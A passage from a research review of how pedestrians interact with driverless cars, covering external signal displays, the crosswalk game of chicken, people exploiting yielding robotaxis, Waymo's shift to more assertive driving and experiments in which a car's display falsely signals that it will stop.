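Yet when respondents were asked what other information they would expect a future AV to communicate, 25 of their 35 answers named a deliberate signal, such as a gesture, a light or a sound. Three named eye contact with the driver. The most common answer was still the vehicle's speed or behaviour, given 10 times.

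The two sets of answers are less contradictory than they look. The question about the future mentioned "other" information and what the car should communicate, which invites people to think of signals. People can also want reassurance that they don't need in order to decide. Their stated wish for signals is decent evidence that a signal would make them more comfortable, but poor evidence that they would look at it. Two-thirds of the respondents were aged 18 to 24, and the researchers deliberately approached people who reacted noticeably to the car, so the public may want signals less than the respondents did.

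### Signalling before the car brakes

A display could be more useful if it came on before the car slowed down. De Winter and Dodou illustrate this with a 2019 virtual-reality experiment by De Clercq and colleagues, in which 28 people held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. Cars approached at 50 km/h, and those that yielded started braking 35 metres away and stopped 7.5 metres short. The display was a set of front brake lights, a moving bar of light, a smile or the word "WALK". It changed when the car was 50, 35 or 20 metres away, which was about a second before braking began, as it began, or after.

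The earlier the display changed, the longer people felt safe. They held the button for 65% of the time when yielding cars had no display, 70% when the display changed late, 76% when it changed as the braking began and 79% when it changed early. The difference was larger in the middle of the approach. When the car was 20 metres away, no more than five of the 28 people felt safe without a display or with a late one, compared with 11 to 20 when the display had changed by the time braking began. "WALK" worked from the first car, while people had to learn what the other displays meant over several encounters.

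The display solves the problem of the slow first seconds of braking only for people who believe it. Participants who pressed the button before the car slowed had no other evidence that it would stop. They were right to believe the display in this experiment, because it changed only on cars that stopped. Participants also pressed a button instead of stepping into a road.

Tran and colleagues made the opposite choice in their experiment. Their car began to brake at 40 metres but did not signal until it was 20 metres away, so that pedestrians would have to watch its movement. A late signal like this is safer because pedestrians can check it against the braking, but it saves little time. An early signal saves the most time because it comes before any other sign of what the car will do.

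### Confidence figures and projected paths

Luo and colleagues had 26 people cross a virtual two-lane street at night in front of a car. The car always stopped, but the participants had not been told it would. In two conditions, it braked smoothly and displayed "Pedestrian Detected" with a percentage, either 90% or 20%. In the other two, it displayed no percentage and moved hesitantly. At its most hesitant, it slowed from 11 metres per second to 2, sped up to 7 and then stopped.

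People felt safer and trusted the car more when it showed a percentage. Even the car that showed 20% seemed more confident, on average, than the cars that hesitated. Three people took the hesitation for a system error, and three thought the car was changing its mind. These results are a reason not to express doubt through movement, but they are weaker evidence about the display, because every car that showed a percentage also braked smoothly and no car braked smoothly without showing one.

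The percentage confused some participants. Four people thought it was the battery level. Another said, "if the car shows 90%, I'd feel safe to cross", but crossing at 90% would be reckless if the figure were the chance that the car would stop. The researchers had invented the figures to represent the software's confidence that it had understood the pedestrian's intentions. A cautious AV stops even when that confidence is low, as this one did, so a figure of 20% could deter people from crossing in front of a car that will wait for them. A pedestrian needs to know the chance that the car will stop for her, but in any car fit for the road that number would be so close to 100% that displaying it would give her almost no information.

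Projected paths show where a vehicle is going, which is useful in places without lanes. Yue, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces*, asked 18 people to walk through a virtual campus among small AVs travelling at up to 10 km/h. Each vehicle projected its path for the next three seconds onto the ground, about eight metres at top speed, and updated it as people moved.

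With several vehicles around them, participants felt safer, trusted the vehicles more and found the walk less demanding when the paths were visible. Without the paths, they often mistook a vehicle that had stopped to yield for one that had malfunctioned. Because its movement did not show why it had stopped, people became tense around it and some waited for all the vehicles to pass. Better driving alone would not fix this undertrust, since the vehicle had already behaved correctly.

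The paths had drawbacks too. Seven people struggled to tell which vehicles were slowing or stopping when several paths were visible, and nine said their trust dropped when the vehicles changed their behavior. Eight felt that pedestrians should have priority in such a space and that the projected paths intruded on it. Yue and colleagues did not test a lone vehicle without a path, so the study cannot show whether a path helps when there is only one vehicle.

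### What robotaxis show

Operators have adopted far simpler displays than these. According to Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018), Ford's test cars had a blinking screen above the windscreen, and Drive.ai was running vans in Dallas with text on LED screens. Waymo had no special signals and was concentrating on preparing its software for unpredictable pedestrians.

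Waymo later began using the dome on its cars' roofs to display messages. TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* describes moving grey and white rectangles, which show that the car is yielding to pedestrians, and a yellow pedestrian symbol, which shows that someone is crossing. The symbol is most useful to drivers behind the car, who may not be able to see why it has stopped. The dome also shows when a passenger is about to get out, so that cyclists can avoid the door (Waymo, 2023). Tran and colleagues report that Mercedes had permission to test, on California freeways, turquoise lights that show only that a car is driving itself.

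If Waymo's cars still show the 2023 messages, a pedestrian who meets one in 2026 has to work out what the rectangles mean. De Clercq's participants learned abstract signals within a few encounters, but they were watching closely and had little else to do. A resident who passes several Waymos a day has far more chances to learn the signals but much less reason to look at the roof.

### Are displays needed?

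de Winter and Dodou collected three arguments against displays and five in favour, and left the question open. The first argument against, that an AV has no missing driver's signal to replace, holds up for routine crossings. But in a car-park study that de Winter and Dodou cite, pedestrians looked at the driver in 65% of encounters. An online experiment by Onkhar and colleagues found that a driver's eye contact made people more willing to cross when the car was slowing or waiting. It had no effect while the car was far away, and it did not persuade people to cross in front of a car that was driving off. What an empty seat takes away thus seems to be reassurance in the last few metres.

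Supporters reply that a display need not replace anything. Others can't see that a human driver plans to slow down until he brakes, but an AV could show its plan earlier. The main evidence for this comes from De Clercq's study of early signals, whose benefit depends on the display being accurate.

Another argument for displays is that people want them. De Clercq's participants ranked the car without one last in 23 cases out of 28. Opinions were more mixed in real traffic. After meeting an automated shuttle with a display, 17 of 30 people thought external communication was necessary, eight found it helpful but unnecessary and five saw no need for it. Sixteen said the display made the shuttle easier to understand or predict, and 14 noticed no difference. In another street study, pedestrians had not noticed the strip of lights but liked the idea once researchers explained it. The Nottingham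 survey fits this pattern, which suggests that people's approval of displays is weak evidence of whether they will use them.

A common objection to these displays is that they distract pedestrians from traffic that may be more dangerous. Field evidence suggests the opposite problem, that people often overlook them. Virtual experiments can hide this when researchers tell participants where to look. In *eHMI for All* (2026), participants read in the introductory text that the automated vehicles would communicate through an additional display. One answer to both problems is to switch the display on only when the situation calls for it. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) proposes doing this by monitoring how the pedestrian and the car respond to each other. This would not help if a pedestrian on a road with several lanes, the setting of *Are eHMIs always helpful?*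 (2026), watched the display on one car and missed another car beside it.

The variety of designs is a more practical obstacle. Dey and colleagues judged that only 25 of the 70 designs they reviewed clearly complied with the rules on coloured vehicle lights. Many researchers favour cyan because it has no established meaning in traffic, but some shades look green. Standards could fix this, though a large operator might do so first by putting the same signal on thousands of cars. People get used to a shared signal. When 102 vehicles at an airport carried a front brake light for three and a half months, the 197 staff who answered questions about it reported good experiences more often than bad ones.

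Supporters also point to crashes that followed a misunderstanding. In a European analysis of 56 collisions at junctions, 36 of the pedestrians and cyclists had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by assuming that the driver had seen them. This is a weaker argument for displays than it appears, because a display can show only what the software has detected and so can't warn a cyclist the sensors have missed.

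A pedestrian can learn something from a missing signal. Luo and colleagues describe a design by Faas and colleagues in which one light shows that the car is driving itself and another comes on when it intends to yield. A pedestrian who sees only the self-driving light has reason to wait. This protects her from a car that has overlooked her, provided she has learned the rule and remembers it in a hurry. But if a car shows the yielding light and then fails to stop, people who have learned to rely on the light may step into the road.

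## Testing the car, taking advantage of it and copying other people

A pedestrian can find out what a driverless car will do by stepping in front of it or by watching someone else do so. Either way she learns quickly, usually that the car gives way. She may then cross where she would have waited for a human driver. If many people do this, the operator has a reason to make its cars yield less readily, and what people have learned would then be out of date.

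### Playing with the car and blocking it

Some people reacted playfully or aggressively to cars that looked driverless but had a hidden driver. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (Moore, Currano and colleagues, 2020) describes ten such cases from five studies that the researchers ran over four years in three countries, using a car with fake laser sensors and stickers reading "Driverless Vehicle". They call the behaviour "griefing", a gamers' word for harassing other players, rather than "bullying", because not everyone meant to be violent or demeaning. They also offer some design principles, which they admit are speculative.

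The hidden-driver studies at Stanford and in the Netherlands involved 67 and 130 pedestrians. If these five studies were of similar size, the ten cases of griefing would amount to perhaps only one encounter in fifty. Moore and colleagues could not say how long the behaviour would take to subside.

How long people keep testing a car probably depends on their motive. Someone who steps out from curiosity, to see whether the car stops, learns the answer after a try or two. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) describes an earlier virtual-reality study in which some teenagers noticed that the cars reacted to them and began playing with the cars by moving back and forth in the road. Their interest would presumably have worn off.

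Protest does not wear off in the same way, because protesters depend on the car stopping every time. In San Francisco in 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel disabled Waymo and Cruise cars by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet, blocking the sensors and cameras. According to Hackaday's *Coning Cars for Fun and Non-Profit* (2023), the group accused the companies of keeping the technology's benefits and leaving the public with its burdens.

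Some people are hostile to autonomous cars. Şahin and colleagues cite news reports of behaviour ranging from rude gestures to pointing a gun, and say that some companies responded by testing unmarked cars. The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car Is A Reminder* describes how a passenger called 911 and Waymo's support line while the car stayed where it was. A human driver could have edged through the harassers. The writer sees no good solution, because a car that could escape would have to behave in ways that might be dangerous.

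### The crosswalk game

Pedestrians can also exploit a driverless car simply to save time, without any hostility. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Millard-Ball argues that pedestrians usually yield to cars today, even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted.

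Şahin and colleagues assign hypothetical payoffs to the game. Saving a moment is worth 1 and losing one is worth −1, while a collision is worth −1,000 to the pedestrian and −100 to the car.

| | The car stops | The car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **She steps out** | She gains 1, the car loses 1 | She loses 1,000, the car loses 100 |
| **She waits** | She loses 1, the car loses 1 | She loses 1, the car gains 1 |

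If the car is certain to stop, only the first column matters, and stepping out is always the better move. If there is some doubt, let p be the chance that the car stops. Stepping out pays when

p − 1,000(1 − p) > −1

which means that p must exceed 99.8%. She should wait if she thinks that more than about one car in 500 would fail to stop.

A human driver, like a driverless car, would rather stop than hit a pedestrian, but the pedestrian cannot be sure the driver has seen her. Millard-Ball argues that a driverless car is never drunk or distracted and obeys the law, so a pedestrian can safely step in front of it. He calls such cars "fundamentally unable to win the game of chicken" (quoted in TransportXtra's *Self-driving cars will pave way for people-friendly streets, says study*). He imagined city centres in 2050 where people cross at will and the cars move very slowly. For the passenger,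 he wrote, it would be like driving among "unaccompanied five-year-old children" (quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*).

Millard-Ball says the argument depends on the car having enough distance to brake. It also depends on pedestrians being able to tell which cars drive themselves, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* discusses. Suppose that human drivers fail to stop for someone who steps out once in a hundred times, and that driverless cars never fail. For a pedestrian who can't tell them apart, stepping out is worth the risk only when more than about four cars in five are driverless. If the driverless cars carry a company's name, stepping out in front of them is worth the risk from their first day on the road.

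The result also depends on how bad a collision is compared with a delay. If being hit is a million times as bad as a moment's delay, which is closer to how most people value their lives, stepping out is worthwhile only if the car fails to stop no more than about twice in a million times. No operator can show a pedestrian that its cars are that reliable when people step out unexpectedly. Whether people exploit the cars therefore depends on whether they treat a car that almost always stops as one that always does.

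### How people behave when they know the car will stop

Şahin and colleagues removed the doubt about whether AVs would yield by telling people that they always would. In their virtual-reality game, 36 people, with an average age of 25, delivered pizzas across a street. Two waves of cars passed, about three seconds apart. A player could either cross in the gap, in front of the second wave's first car, or wait until the road was clear.

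The car was either an AV, which always stopped when the player stepped out, or a human-driven car, which stopped only if the player gestured and pressed a button, and then only half the time. A delivery earned one point, or two if it was quick. In urgent rounds, only players who took the gap could be quick enough to earn the second point.

| | Chance of crossing | Chance of crossing when the risk was equal |
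|---|---|---|
| Car with a human driver | 26% | 72% |
| AV | 73% | 71% |
| Not urgent | 35% | 66% |
| Urgent | 49% | 78% |
| Player alone | 38% | 81% |
| Police officer present | 16% | 36% |
| Mother and child waiting | 39% | 73% |
| Another person crossing | 74% | 100% |

The first column shows that people crossed almost three times as often in front of AVs as in front of human drivers. The second column includes only the rounds in which the human driver would stop if asked, and there the gap disappeared. Şahin and colleagues conclude that people exploited the AV because it was safe, not because it was a machine.

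The experiment is fairly good evidence for this, but the comparison has one weakness. People who crossed in front of a human driver in those rounds had usually just seen him flash his headlights to agree to stop. They were responding to one driver's promise, whereas the experimenters had promised before the game began that the AV would stop. An AV that did not always stop would have made a stricter test, and the team recommend one for future work.

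In rounds that were not urgent, players received two points whether they crossed early or waited, yet the fitted model implies that about two-thirds still crossed early in front of an AV. They may have disliked waiting or enjoyed the game, and the most they could lose in a collision was a bonus. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the direction of the effect than about how many people would cross early on a real street.

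*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) comes closer to real conditions. In the experiment, 27 people each crossed 20 times in front of an approaching AV, which a human operator could stop in an emergency. The operator did so three times. The pedestrians involved in those stops all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard.

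The researchers then fitted a game-theoretic model to the crossings, to find how bad a collision would have to seem to explain when people gave way. In the best fit, being hit was only as bad as a three-second delay. Nobody values their safety so little, so the figure must mostly reflect how unlikely a collision seemed. Someone who thought a collision was as bad as a million-second delay would behave the same way if she believed that, when neither side gave way, the chance of one was about three in a million. People can evidently treat a car as certain to stop, but here their confidence came partly from the human operator, and a robotaxi doesn't carry one.

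### Feeling less guilty towards a machine

The crosswalk game leaves out consideration for others. Many pedestrians wait because they don't want to force a driver to brake, and they may not feel the same about software. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues tested this in *Algorithm exploitation* (2021) with nine experiments in which people in the United States played economic games online for small sums of money.

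In one of the games, chicken, each player earned 70 points if both gave way. If only one gave way, that player earned 20 and the other 100, and if neither did, both earned nothing. Players gave way in 69% of games against a person but 56% of games against an AI. Lower trust cannot explain the difference, because players expected an AI to give way about as often as a person (70% and 67%).

The difference was larger when people knew that their partner had already cooperated. In a trust game, the first player can pass up a safe 30 points each and let the second decide whether to share (70 points each) or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Three-quarters of second players shared with a human partner, and 34% with an AI. In another game, people could repay an act of pure kindness. About 43% repaid a person and 22% an AI, and those who took advantage of their partner felt significantly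 less guilty when it was an AI.

People exploited the AI when they gained by doing so, not simply to beat it. In a game where players who betrayed their partner lost points but left the partner with even fewer, they cooperated about as often with the AI (80%) as with a person (86%).

These results weaken Şahin and colleagues' conclusion, since here it did matter that the partner was a machine. But the stakes were very different. In the game of chicken, refusing to give way earns more on average whenever the chance that the other player gives way is above 40%. At the crossing, stepping out was the better choice on average only if the chance that the car would give way was above 99.8%. Fear of being hit is the main influence on whether a pedestrian steps out, and guilt probably matters most once she feels safe. Guilt might affect whether she hurries, waits for a gap so that the car need not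 stop, or lets it go first.

When Karpus and colleagues repeated the chicken game with AIs described differently, more people cooperated and the exploitation was weaker. They thought people's greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic explained part of the change. The result also may not extend to robotaxis carrying passengers, who lose time when a pedestrian forces the car to stop. The AI in the study did not act for a particular person, and Karpus and colleagues leave such games to future work. But close to half of Waymo's recent Californian mileage was driven with no rider aboard, so a pedestrian often has no passenger to feel guilty about delaying.

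Attitudes to machines also vary between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025), 600 people in Japan played two of the games. In the trust game, 56% of second players shared with the AI and 66% with a person, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who exploited the AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among Americans. The sample was too small to rule out some exploitation in Japan, but the gap between the countries was statistically significant. Americans' behaviour is therefore an uncertain guide to how pedestrians will behave around the other large group of robotaxis, in China.

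### Following other people across

At a busy crossing, people can easily learn what a car will do by watching someone else step out. In the Şahin game, players crossed far more often when another pedestrian was crossing, as the table shows. However, that pedestrian had stopped the traffic by walking out, so players could follow safely, which Şahin and colleagues call free-riding. Following someone into the road in front of a stopped robotaxi is also free-riding.

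Following other pedestrians is riskier when the car hasn't yet stopped. Suppose a pedestrian thinks there is an 80% chance that a car is stopping, and that strangers step out nine times in ten when a car is stopping and one time in ten when it is not. Seeing one stranger step out should raise her estimate to 97%. If she then sees two more and treats all three as independent judges, her estimate will reach 99.97%, more than enough to cross in the game above. But if the other two were only following the first, they add no information, and her estimate should stay at 97%. Economists call this an information cascade. *You'll Never Walk Alone* (Alam, Dey and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of French and Japanese pedestrians in which early crossers set off a series of risky crossings by others.

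The presence of other people can also make pedestrians more cautious. Şahin and colleagues cite studies in which pedestrians crossed on red more often when alone than when several people were waiting. In their own game, a waiting mother and child made no difference to crossing overall, although most players said they would be more careful around children in real life. A police officer sharply reduced crossing, but the officer could also stop players and take away their points for that round. The chance of being caught was 50%, though players did not know this, so an urgent dash was worth one point on average, the same as waiting. Players may have been protecting their scores rather than respecting authority.

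Recent experiments have begun to include a second pedestrian. Alam and colleagues had 50 people stand at a virtual kerb beside a life-sized figure while an AV approached at 50 km/h and either stopped or drove past. Participants held a trigger whenever they felt that crossing would be unsafe. They felt much safer when the car was yielding, and safer still when a light on it signalled this. Their distance from the other person had a modest effect. Because the figure always stood still, the experiment shows that a bystander's mere presence matters little, but it does not test whether people copy each other.

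In *Does Another Pedestrian Matter?* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), two people walked together in a virtual copy of an Amsterdam street, each seeing the other's movements through an avatar. The AV always yielded, though nobody had told the participants it would. Crossing with someone else significantly changed how people moved, and standing farther from the car affected how long they waited and how they looked at it. But everyone had first crossed alone 12 times, so some of the change may have come from learning that the car stops.

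Feng and colleagues also describe two earlier studies, with ordinary traffic shown on large screens, in which pairs often took the same gap even though nobody had told them to stay together. If pairs also do this in front of AVs, the second person's safety depends on the car waiting for both of them.

### Robotaxis in real traffic

Millard-Ball's pedestrians know that the car will stop for them. In the cities where robotaxis operate, people have seen the cars stop for many other reasons. Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied this in *The Halting Problem* (2023), which analyses 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos. According to the University of Copenhagen (2023), they examined short sequences in depth instead of counting events across many. This method suits questions about how road users negotiate, but people chose which videos to upload, so the footage can't show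 how often anything happens.

*Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) describes driving as a conversation in movement, in which road users combine small elements of motion to make and accept offers, show urgency and express preferences. A human driver who slows and leaves a space, for example, is offering it. *Driverless cars*, the original version of the article in The Conversation, describes how self-driving cars tend to stop in the middle of the road as soon as their software detects an apparent problem. A pedestrian who takes such a stop for an offer will cross, usually safely. She will also come away with more confidence in the car than is justified, because it was not stopping for her.

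Other residents have learned not to rely on the cars to yield. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes public comments calling the cars "erratic, unpredictable" and saying that they fail to yield on crossings. People who write such comments are more likely than most to have had a bad experience. But the CNN investigation that Maxwell summarised also found San Francisco residents who reported close calls involving schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Nobody can check how common the near misses are, because some places do not require operators to report them. An Arizona bill that would have required this failed.

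Both lessons can be accurate. If a car stops for 999 people in a thousand, almost everyone will believe that it always stops, and a few people will have good reason to say that it doesn't. The first group is at more risk, as the game shows. When the car stops 99.9% of the time, stepping out is the better choice under the payoffs in the table, but not if a collision is a million times as bad as a delay.

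### When the operator changes the software

*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) says that Waymo's cars were for years the most polite drivers on the road in San Francisco. They waited at stop signs when another car arrived at the same time, and they let other drivers in, until the company changed them.

SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported in June that the cars had begun rolling forward at crossings once a pedestrian had almost cleared the road, which human drivers often do although it is technically against the rules. By December, Waymo's Chris Ludwick had told Bindley that the company was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which he called necessary for expanding in such a busy city. Alabama Public Radio's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) also attributed the new behaviour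 to a change in programming. The changes Maxwell reported in 2026 concerned freeways and flooded roads, so pedestrians learned little from them.

Marc Schreiber, a San Francisco resident, encountered the new driving style at a crossing, when a waiting Waymo began to accelerate just after he had passed in front of it. He told Bindley that he was caught off guard and then thought the company had made the programming more aggressive. That one surprise changed his view of the whole fleet, and he was right to generalize from one car because the cars share their software.

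Waymo argues that the new style makes its cars easier to predict. David Margines, a product director, said that an assertive driver does "things that you expect other humans on the road to do", and that the change had also made the cars safer. SFist had not seen the data behind the safety claim. The argument about predictability is plausible for people encountering an AV for the first time, since they will base their expectations largely on human drivers. It is weaker for residents with years of experience of the old style, who have to revise the expectations they formed from it.

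Assertive driving also lowers trust. *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, a 2019 virtual-reality experiment with 30 people, compared defensive, normal and aggressive AVs. According to Şahin and colleagues, people trusted the defensive ones more, though the effect depended on whether the crossing had a traffic light. If people have begun to exploit a car or assume that it will wait indefinitely, slightly lower trust may better match how the car actually behaves.

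Whether assertiveness discourages exploitation is a separate question. In the table, stepping out is worth two units more than waiting when the car is certain to stop. An operator could cancel that advantage without any risk of collision by making crossing slower or less pleasant, for example by having the car creep forward. Şahin and colleagues describe a similar earlier proposal, in which AVs replace the remote threat of a crash with frequent mild penalties. A rolling start comes too late to work as a penalty, because the pedestrian has almost finished crossing. It saves the passenger a second or two and mostly affects people who are slow to clear the road or who follow someone else across.

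The reports do not show that exploitation caused the change, either. Ludwick said that passive cars disrupt traffic, and Margines wanted passengers to arrive sooner. The reports quote neither of them blaming pedestrians who stepped out on purpose. Police may also limit how assertively operators let their cars drive. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but could not ticket it because it had no driver. Maxwell reports that California has since adopted rules that allow such tickets.

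Nobody appears to have measured how bystanders adjusted to the new driving style. The news reports rest on anecdotes and ride-alongs. The 2026 study *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* uses recordings of real encounters, but it models how people change speed from moment to moment within a single crossing, not how they learn over months. Formal learning rules differ on how many new encounters a long-standing resident would need to adjust.

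Waymo could use its cars' cameras to compare how early people stepped out, and how often they hesitated in the road, before and after a software update. Outside researchers could do the same with a camera at one busy crossing, but they would need to know when the software changed. A bystander cannot see which version a car is running, and she has no reason to suspect that the software has changed until the car's behaviour surprises her.

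## When a car signals that it will stop and does not

Marc Schreiber changed his mind about a whole fleet after one Waymo surprised him, but we can't tell from one anecdote how common that reaction is or how long it lasts. Researchers study this with failure trials. Participants encounter a virtual car that behaves consistently until they have learned the pattern, and then the researchers deliberately break it. In most of these experiments, the pattern is that a display on the car comes on when the car is going to stop.

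A failure can change how much a pedestrian says she trusts the car, when she steps out in front of the next one, and which cue she relies on. These need not change together. She might call the display untrustworthy and still start crossing as soon as it lights up, or rate it as trustworthy again but wait until she sees the car braking.

### How the experiments broke the pattern

Holländer and colleagues blocked the virtual pavement with a waste container and placed a banknote in the middle of the road to give participants reasons to cross. A green figure on the front of the approaching car meant that it would stop, and a yellow hand meant that it would not. The nine people in the fault group saw the wrong symbol on the ninth of their 12 crossings. About half of them saw the green figure on a car that drove on, and the others saw the yellow hand on a car that stopped.

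Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, ran a larger experiment with 60 students and university staff in the walk-in simulator at Leeds. In each trial a car came round a blind corner at 30 mph. In every block of 12 trials, the car braked with a pulsing band of white light on in six, braked without the light in two, and drove past without the light in four. The consent form explained that a lit car was yielding and an unlit car might or might not yield.

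Half of the participants saw the light come on one second before the car began to brake (the early-light group), and the other half saw it one second after (the late-light group). By the end of the third block, each participant had seen 18 cars light up in the main experiment, and all of them had braked. On trial 37 the light came on and the car kept going at 30 mph. After 12 more normal trials, the same thing happened on trial 50.

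Both teams tested young, mostly student samples. Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) tested 17 people aged 65 to 77 as well as 19 aged 23 to 38 in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*. Participants watched videos of a car approaching at 15 km/h across a car park and imagined that they wanted to cross an empty parking space. A steady light in the windscreen meant the car was driving itself, and a sweeping light meant it would let them cross.

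The car's light and movement agreed in the first 18 videos but disagreed in six of the next 18. In three of these, the sweeping light came on and the car drove straight on, which did no harm because it never entered the parking space. In the other three, the car turned into the space with only the steady light showing, which could have led to a collision. The videos ended during the turn, so nobody saw whether the car would have stopped.

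### Who stepped into the road

The first time a car in Leeds lit its signal but did not stop, 19 of the 53 people in the analysis (36%) were on the road as it passed. Each of them had already met 12 unlit cars that did not brake, and someone was on the road in only four of those 636 encounters, so people were clearly responding to the light.

The car would not have hit all 19. It was 1.9 metres wide in a 4.2-metre lane, so it would have missed anyone less than about a metre from the kerb. Some other participants started to cross, saw that the car was not slowing and stepped back in time.

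People had very little time to notice that the signal was wrong. The light came on when the car was 38 metres away, 2.8 seconds before it reached them. Walking across the lane takes about three seconds, so even someone who left the kerb as soon as the light came on would not have got across. Waiting a second to check would have told them little, because the start of braking is so hard to see.

Kaleefathullah and colleagues call stepping out in this way misuse, meaning that the pedestrian followed the light without evaluating it critically. That seems harsh on people who had been told that a lit car was yielding and had seen every earlier lit car do so. The term has some support, though, because the other two-thirds had the same instructions and experience but stayed off the road or got back to the kerb in time.

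The team had expected the early-light group to do worse, since those participants had learned to set off before the car slowed. The two groups did about equally badly, with 10 of 28 people on the road in the early-light group and 9 of 25 in the late-light group. But the team switched the light on at 38 metres for everyone, the average for the two groups. The speeds and braking rates imply that the early-light group was used to seeing it at about 46 or 56 metres, and the late-light group at about 21 or 31. The false signal came later than usual for one group and earlier than usual for the other, which may have hidden a real difference between them.

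In the experiment by Holländer and colleagues, all nine people in the fault group waited, whichever mistake the car made. Those who saw the yellow hand on a stopping car obeyed the display and waited unnecessarily, while those who saw the green figure on a car that drove on ignored the display and stayed safe. Both groups behaved as if they would cross only when the display and the car's movement agreed.

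Only four or five people faced the dangerous mistake, too few to show that people here were less likely to step out than those in Leeds. If each of them had been as likely to step out as the people in Leeds, the chance that none would do so was still between one in nine and one in six. The car was also slower, at 30 km/h instead of 48, which gave people longer to see that it was not braking.

### The people left out of the analysis

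The Leeds figure of 36% leaves out seven of the 60 participants. The researchers removed anyone who was on the road, or already across it, in more than six of the 18 encounters in which the car did not brake. They had put the car behind a blind corner to keep people from crossing before it arrived, but these seven still did in 83 of their 126 encounters. They often walked quickly without slowing down, and the car sometimes ran them over. The researchers considered this unrealistic.

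In *External Human-Machine Interfaces can fail!*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, Kaleefathullah (2020) recorded what some participants said. One had forgotten that the car was automated. Another, asked why he was being careless, replied that he always expected an AV to stop for him in real life and had expected the same in the simulator.

The experiment was designed to detect overtrust like that man's, though he overtrusted the car and not the light. He also walked out in front of unlit cars, so removing him makes sense when testing whether the light misled people, but less sense when estimating how many people a car would hit if it failed to stop. Between 32% and 43% of all 60 participants had walked out, depending on what the seven did at the first failure.

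The exclusions also affect the comparison with unlit cars. Almost nobody walked in front of a car that gave no signal when the seven were excluded, but a noticeable minority did when they were included, so the light would then account for a smaller part of the danger. The researchers repeated their statistical tests on the full sample and report generally the same results.

### What people said afterwards

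After every crossing, the Leeds participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they trusted the car and how risky the situation felt. The thesis gives averages for 54 people, one more than the later paper, because its analysis leaves out six participants instead of seven. The table covers only cars with the light on and combines the two rates of braking. The last two rows show how far into the road people had walked 7.5 seconds after the trial began, a measure calculated in the thesis only for cars that yielded.

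| | Block before the first failure | First failure | Block after it | Second failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust, early light** | 8.1 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| **Trust, late light** | 7.4 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| **Risk, early light** | 2.4 | 8.7 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| **Risk, late light** | 3.4 | 8.9 | 3.6 | 8.7 |
| **Distance into the road, early light** | 2.2 m | Not applicable | 1.4 m | Not applicable |
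| **Distance into the road, late light** | 1.0 m | Not applicable | 0.6 m | Not applicable |

Trust fell sharply at the first failure and recovered almost immediately, but not completely. Kaleefathullah and colleagues found that both groups entered the road significantly later in the block after the failure than in the block before it, but trust and perceived risk changed significantly only in the early-light group. The late-light group's loss of trust came close to significance (p = 0.057).

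The gap between trust ratings and behaviour was wider at the second failure. Only five of the 53 people were on the road this time, and none of them came from the early-light group. Yet that group rated its trust at 1.7, almost as low as at the first failure, when 10 of its members had been on the road. People who rate their trust seconds after a failure seem to be judging the car that has just passed, and their ratings are a poor guide to how much they will rely on the next one.

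The ratings in the experiment by Holländer and colleagues followed a similar course. Participants rated their safety, their trust in the display and their confidence in the car from 1 to 5. All three ratings began in the upper half of the scale and rose slightly, dropped sharply in the fault group on the ninth crossing, and recovered on the tenth. Confidence in the whole car fell even though the fault was in the display.

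The statistical support for this drop is weak. The researchers compared the two groups' ratings across all 12 crossings and did not test for a change at the ninth. They found significant differences in safety and confidence, but the people who saw a fault gave the higher ratings. Their confidence averaged 4.01, compared with 3.56 for people who never saw one. The test also treated the 108 ratings in each group as if they came from 108 people instead of nine. The evidence for the fall and quick recovery is therefore a chart of averages from nine people, though the Leeds results make the pattern more believable.

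Answers to the final questionnaire may help explain why ratings can recover so fast. Only two of the nine people in the fault group said that the car had not behaved as they expected, and nobody told the experimenter that the display or the car had made a mistake. Some may have thought that they had misread the situation during the faulty crossing. Others may have been judging the session as a whole, in which 11 of the 12 crossings went normally.

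Trust can recover more slowly than behaviour. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* (2024) compared a display of the car's state with a display of its intention. Trust fell sharply after the car failed to yield. People soon went back to crossing as they had before, but their trust took longer to return. Measuring only trust would therefore have overestimated how cautious people were at the kerb.

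Hensch and colleagues collected ratings but no data on crossing. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the light averaged 4.75 at the start, 5.32 after the 18 consistent videos and 4.04 after the block with six malfunctions. The last figure is significantly below the first, so malfunctions in a third of the videos more than cancelled the trust gained from the faultless run. But participants gave only one rating for the whole block, with the malfunctions scattered through it, and the experiment ended there. The study therefore doesn't show whether trust recovered between malfunctions, as it did in Leeds, or whether it would have recovered afterwards.

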